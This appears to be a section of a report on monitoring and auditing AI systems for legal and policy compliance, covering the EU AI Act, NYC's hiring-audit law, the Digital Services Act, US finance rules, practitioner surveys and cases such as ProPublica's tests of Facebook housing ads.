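An auditor can't give assurance that a system is "safe" or "fair" without criteria for those words. Vadlamani and colleagues complain that much work on AI safety relies on recognising unsafe behaviour on sight. Ready-made tools don't solve this problem. Waltersdorfer and colleagues cite a World Privacy Forum finding that many popular fairness tools use a US rule of thumb for hiring, which may have no standing elsewhere.

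The usual reply is to audit the company against its own promises. The consent rule shows this can work, since its terms are narrow enough to define. But a company can then earn a favorable audit opinion by promising little. If the bank's policy allowed a 30-point gap in approval rates, an auditor could truthfully report that the bank complied with it.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to assess a company against regulations and good industry practice as well as its own policies, and to choose their own measures where necessary. This gives private auditors some power to decide what is acceptable. It seems safer for an auditor to publish the criteria with the opinion, and to decline the work if no criteria exist that users of the opinion would accept.

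### Dashboards mistaken for assurance

Many companies display their monitors' results on a dashboard, where a row of green lights can look like an auditor's approval. Suppose the bank's dashboard shows that 99.9% of emails comply with the consent rule. If the agent sent 10,000 emails, 10 were unlawful. But if only 500 of the emails were ads, 2% of the ads violated the rule. A light can also stay green because the monitor has crashed and can't raise an alarm.

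Dashboards are still useful despite this, but they should be labelled properly. Managers who see an alarm within minutes can stop a faulty campaign, while an auditor's report may arrive months later. The retailer could benefit from the same display if it showed the monitor's recall, the share of emails checked, and the date and scope of the last independent test. If the auditor last tested the labeller in February and the bank replaced it in April, the display should mark every figure since the replacement as unaudited.

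## What laws require and what organisations do

Laws on AI, credit, hiring and data protection all require some monitoring. Some require logs, a few provide for tests, and many leave the method to the organisation. A bank, for example, must keep certain records by law but can choose what its dashboard shows.

### The EU AI Act

Most of the monitoring duties in the EU's AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems. A stand-alone system is high-risk if it serves a purpose listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring or credit scoring. AI in a product is high-risk if it affects safety and the product needs an outside safety assessment, as some medical devices do.

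Under the Act, a provider develops a system and markets it or puts it into service under its own name, and a deployer uses the system. The bank built its credit-scoring model and also uses it, so the bank is both provider and deployer. Its customer-service agent is not used for any purpose on the list, so the duties below do not apply to that agent.

| Duty | Who has it | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Build the system so that it records events automatically (Article 12) | Provider | Logs |
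| Keep those logs for at least six months (Article 19) | Provider | Logs |
| Keep those logs for at least six months (Article 26(6)) | Deployer | Logs |
| Monitor the system's operation (Article 26(5)) | Deployer | Open |
| Collect and analyse data on the system throughout its lifetime (Article 72) | Provider | Open |

#### When the duties start

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed the duties in Articles 12, 19 and 26 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, 16 months later than planned, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products. The stated reason is that technical standards and national authorities were not ready on time.

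The postponement does not cover the chapter containing Article 72, so the article has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But the postponement does cover the rules that define high-risk systems and the requirements used to measure compliance under Article 72. In practice, the duty therefore seems to have nothing to apply to until December 2027.

The Act will apply to a high-risk system already in use on the start date only if its design changes significantly after that date. Systems meant for public authorities are an exception and must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes. If the bank puts its scoring model into service in November 2027 and makes no significant change to the design, none of the duties in the table will apply to that model. The bank therefore has a reason not to redesign the model, even if a new design would be fairer.

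#### What the logs must contain

*Article 12*, as published on the European Commission's website, requires logs to record events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, and to monitoring by the provider and the deployer. It specifies minimum contents only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Those systems' logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match, and who verified the result.

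For a credit-scoring model, the provider has to work out what to log from the three purposes in Article 12. The article does not mention applicants' sex or loan officers' overrides, and the bank can't check its approval-rate rule without records of both. It also does not require a hash chain or any other protection against later changes to the log. The standard ISO/IEC 24970 may settle some of these details.

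Six months is also short for a lender. If the bank deletes its logs after six months, an annual audit will find half of the year's records missing, and if a borrower defaults two years after the decision, the logs of that decision will be gone. But six months is only the minimum, and both retention duties require a period appropriate to the system's purpose, subject to other laws, particularly on data protection.

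#### What monitoring has to involve

Deployers must monitor a system according to the provider's instructions for use, so the monitoring required depends largely on what those instructions contain. Under Article 26 of the AI Act, as activeMind.legal reproduces it, a financial institution meets this duty by following the internal-governance rules in financial-services law. The Act therefore adds little to what a bank must already do as a deployer.

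Its duty as a provider is broader. The text in activeMind.legal's *Article 72* requires providers to "actively and systematically" gather and analyse data that lets them evaluate "continuous compliance". This means compliance with the Act's own requirements, such as those on accuracy and human oversight, not with every policy the bank has adopted. The data may come from deployers or "other sources", which could include logs, complaints or probes, so "actively" does not mean active probing here.

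The provider must write a monitoring plan. The European Commission was going to prescribe a template, but under the 2026 regulation it will instead publish guidance with a voluntary one. The guidance is due by 2 September 2027, three months before the duties for stand-alone systems start. A voluntary template lets each provider fit the plan to its own organisation but will probably make plans harder to compare.

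Providers must also report serious incidents to the authorities, generally within 15 days of learning of them. The Act's definition of a serious incident includes violations of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, so if the bank's monitoring reveals unlawful discrimination, the bank may have to report it.

#### Where the Act provides for tests

The Act requires providers to test high-risk systems before release, but none of the duties in the table requires them to probe a live one. Article 77 has the clearest provision for outside tests. If a system's documents don't show whether it violated fundamental rights, an equality body can ask the market surveillance authority to organise technical tests of the system.

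A new Article 4a indirectly affects the choice between logs and probes. It allows providers and deployers to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to detect bias, but only if other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. Invented applicants are synthetic data, so the bank can probably use matched pairs to test whether ethnicity changes a decision on an otherwise identical application, without using customers' real ethnicity. Comparing actual approval rates by ethnicity requires real data, so the exception could apply there.

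The bank would have to restrict access to the data and delete it once it had corrected the bias, which would make later checks harder. The article explicitly does not require deployers to look for bias. A person's sex is not legally classed as sensitive data, so the bank's existing rules do not depend on this exception.

### Older laws that cover the service agent

The bank's agent falls outside the high-risk rules, but other EU laws already apply to what it does. If the bank relies on consent to use personal data, the General Data Protection Regulation requires it to be able to show that the person consented, which in practice means keeping a record of each opt-in.

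Like the bank's consent rule, EU law generally requires consent before a company sends marketing emails, but it makes an exception when the company advertises its own similar products to existing customers. The bank's rule has no such exception, so some emails that violate it may still be lawful.

The bank's complaint rule sets no deadline, but EU law requires the bank to answer complaints about payments, normally within 15 business days and in exceptional cases within 35. The bank's complaint files are enough to check whether it meets these deadlines.

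### Other regimes

| Regime | Main requirement | Method |
|---|---|---|
| New York City's hiring law | Independent bias audit within the past year | Mostly logs of past decisions; test data if these are too few |
| EU Digital Services Act | Independent audit every year | Logs, documents and tests |
| US guidance on banks' models | Ongoing monitoring | Open |
| FINRA's rules for US brokers | Supervision and record-keeping | Logs; otherwise open |
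| Illinois SB 315 | Independent audit every year from 2028 | An audit can draw on either |

#### New York City's law on hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144 forbids employers to use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has examined the tool for bias within the past year. The city has enforced the law since July 2023. The auditor calculates the tool's selection rate for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two, then divides each rate by the highest rate in its category. If a tool selects 60% of men and 54% of women, the ratio for women is 0.90.

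The calculation normally uses records of real applicants. The city's rules allow test data when there are too few records for a statistically significant audit. The employer must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.50 and still comply with it, though the employer may be violating other laws. Replacing the model does not by itself trigger a new audit before the year is up.

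In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of the city's enforcement. The responsible city department had received only two complaints in two years. When the comptroller's staff called the city's helpline with test complaints, 75% of the calls went to the wrong place. The department had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance; the state's auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies. The auditors were looking for missing audits and notices, so the figures don't show whether any tool treated applicants unfairly.

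*Null Compliance* (Lucas Wright and others, 2024) describes a search of 391 employers' websites that found 18 audit reports. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and each employer decides whether its own tool does. So an outsider can't tell whether an employer without a report is violating the law or has concluded that it doesn't apply.

#### Audits under the Digital Services Act

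The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor checks whether the company meets its duties under the Act, including the duty to assess and reduce the risks of its recommendation systems. The auditor then gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative.

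This regime provides for both methods. The Commission's 2023 rules on these audits require reasonable assurance and define a test to include experiments and other checks on algorithmic systems. An auditor could therefore read a platform's moderation records and open test accounts to see what the platform recommends.

The Act also gives outside researchers a right to some data. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for several violations, including obstructing researchers' access to public data. For AI that is part of such a platform, the European Union also treats these risk assessments and audits as the first step in checking compliance with the AI Act.

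#### Models in US finance

In 2026, US bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance. The new guidance covers scoring models but not AI agents. It is not legally binding, and it lets banks choose their monitoring methods.

US credit law generally requires lenders to keep consumer loan applications and related records for 25 months after they tell the applicant the decision. The law doesn't require lenders to send test inputs, but it encourages them to. If a lender runs a "self-test" and corrects the likely violations it finds, regulators and private plaintiffs generally can't obtain the results.

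The protection covers only tests that produce new information, such as those using matched pairs of fictitious customers, and not analyses of existing loan files. If a bank finds discrimination in its logs, others may therefore be able to use that finding against it, whereas the bank could keep the same finding from a matched-pair test private. This may lead lenders to neglect their logs, although logs are the only way to measure real approval rates.

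FINRA, an industry body with regulatory powers, oversees securities brokers. Its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report*, published in December 2025, explains how existing duties apply to generative AI and creates no new ones. It suggests that firms store prompts and outputs, record which model version they used and when, and have people check outputs regularly for errors and bias. It also suggests that firms track AI agents' actions and decisions and limit what the agents can do.

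Federal rules also require brokers to keep business communications for at least three years. An electronic archive must either make records impossible to alter or keep a time-stamped trail of every change. Article 12 of the AI Act has no comparable requirement.

#### Illinois SB 315

Illinois adopted SB 315 in July 2026. From 2028, it requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers, the companies that build the most advanced AI models. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first US state law to require such audits. The company that rents the bank a language model may be a large frontier developer, though the bank itself is not.

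The value of these audits will depend on what the auditors can access. An auditor who sees only documents can check what a developer has promised, but needs logs or tests to find out how its models behave. Even a thorough audit of the developer would not show whether the bank's agent follows the consent rule, because that also depends on the bank's instructions, tools and records.

### What organisations do

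Naveed, Grundy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, surveyed 91 people in 11 countries who work with machine learning. Of these, 77% said they monitor systems in production. Of the whole sample, 47% used automated monitoring, 19% monitored manually and 9% relied on user feedback.

The 77% covers monitoring of any kind, including response times and server load. When participants chose what they considered most important to monitor, regulatory compliance received 6% of the choices, half as many as model performance. Fairness and bias received 8%, but few participants reported monitoring them.

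The sample is also a weak basis for estimates about the whole industry. The researchers recruited 63 participants mainly through LinkedIn and other social media, and 28 through a website that pays people to take part in studies. More than three quarters lived in Pakistan, Australia or the United States, and two thirds worked in teams of at most ten people. All answers were self-reported. Even a random sample of 91 would have a margin of error of about 9 percentage points.

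An earlier survey of 188 practitioners found that most models in production go unmonitored. This need not conflict with the 2025 survey, which counted people rather than models, so an engineer who monitors only one of five models would count as a "yes".

The better source on compliance is the November 2026 literature review by Naveed and colleagues, which covers 94 academic and industry sources. Compliance and governance were among the less frequently monitored properties. Monitoring them usually relies on rule checks that software can run, but people still do much of the log inspection. The review lists nine techniques for detecting problems, from statistical tests to language-model judges. All nine analyse data that the system has already produced or received, and none sends it test inputs. Existing practice is therefore largely passive, as are most of the legal duties.

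A company that has a monitor may also be unable to prove that it ran. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, lists proof of monitoring and log retention among the evidence that smaller companies are likely to lack. According to the article, companies also tend to offer an organisational chart as evidence of human oversight. Better evidence would name the reviewer, state what triggers an intervention, and record what happened when the system behaved abnormally.

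### Obstacles to compliance monitoring

The NIST report by Rao and colleagues names two obstacles specific to compliance. First, few organisations track violations of their terms of service. Workshop participants were especially worried about models that other people can retrain, for instance to produce child sexual abuse material. Second, developers publish little about how they respond to violations, so outsiders can't tell whether they enforce their rules.

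The other obstacle is the number of policies, which differ between countries and keep changing. The postponement of the AI Act, for example, took effect on 27 July, so a company that had planned for August 2026 had to revise its timetable only days before the original date. ISO standards and the AI Act also define "AI system" differently, according to research cited in the NIST report, so a company that follows a standard could leave out a system that the law covers.

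Several of the general obstacles in the report also affect compliance. Logs are often scattered across machines and companies. Privacy law or a contract may prevent a company from sharing them, and a company may not want to reveal unfavourable results anyway. One participant asked, "How do we trust internal compliance monitoring when there are many compliance failures?" The report does not include an answer because its purpose was to collect such problems.

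Companies that build on rented models have particular difficulty getting the information they need. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, worked with staff of the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo on a design for a hiring system that uses another company's language model. Under the AI Act, the company that builds the hiring system is responsible for its compliance. But it may be unable to get the technical details it needs to demonstrate compliance before or after release, and a full log of its own system would not supply them.

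### Violations that outside tests exposed

A job applicant uncovered apparent age discrimination at iTutorGroup, an online tutoring company, with a single matched pair of applications. Her first, in 2020, was rejected immediately. According to the US agency that enforces employment-discrimination law, she then sent an otherwise identical application with a more recent birth date and got an interview. The agency alleged that the company's software automatically rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. The alleged fault was a fixed rule in the software rather than something a model had learned. iTutorGroup denied wrongdoing but paid $365,000 in 2023 to settle the case.

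In 2016 journalists at ProPublica bought a Facebook advertisement aimed at people looking for housing and excluded users whom Facebook associated with certain ethnic groups. Facebook approved it within 15 minutes, although US law forbids housing advertisements that discriminate by race. In February 2017 Facebook announced stricter rules and machine-learning software to identify housing, job and credit advertisements.

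ProPublica tested the new safeguards that November. It submitted dozens of rental housing ads that excluded groups such as African Americans, Jews and Spanish speakers, and Facebook approved every one. The company called this a failure of enforcement and said a technical fault had kept the ads from triggering the extra review.

ProPublica found this violation by active probing. If it submitted 24 advertisements and each counts as an independent test, the safeguards' recall for such advertisements was at most about 12%, with 95% confidence. The probes could not show how many real landlords had excluded the same groups; counting them would have required searching Facebook's own records.

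Researchers later tested the algorithm that decides which users see an advertisement. In 2019 Muhammad Ali and colleagues bought housing advertisements with identical target audiences and found that Facebook showed them to groups with different racial make-ups, depending on the advertisements' content. The US Justice Department sued Facebook's owner, Meta, in 2022 over housing advertisements on its platform, and Meta settled without admitting liability.

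The settlement relies on passive monitoring. Meta compares the people who see a housing advertisement with the people who were eligible to see it, and an independent reviewer checks the results. By the end of 2023, the two groups' makeup by sex had to differ by at most 10% for 91.7% of the housing advertisements covered, and their makeup by estimated race or ethnicity had to differ by at most 10% for 81.0%.
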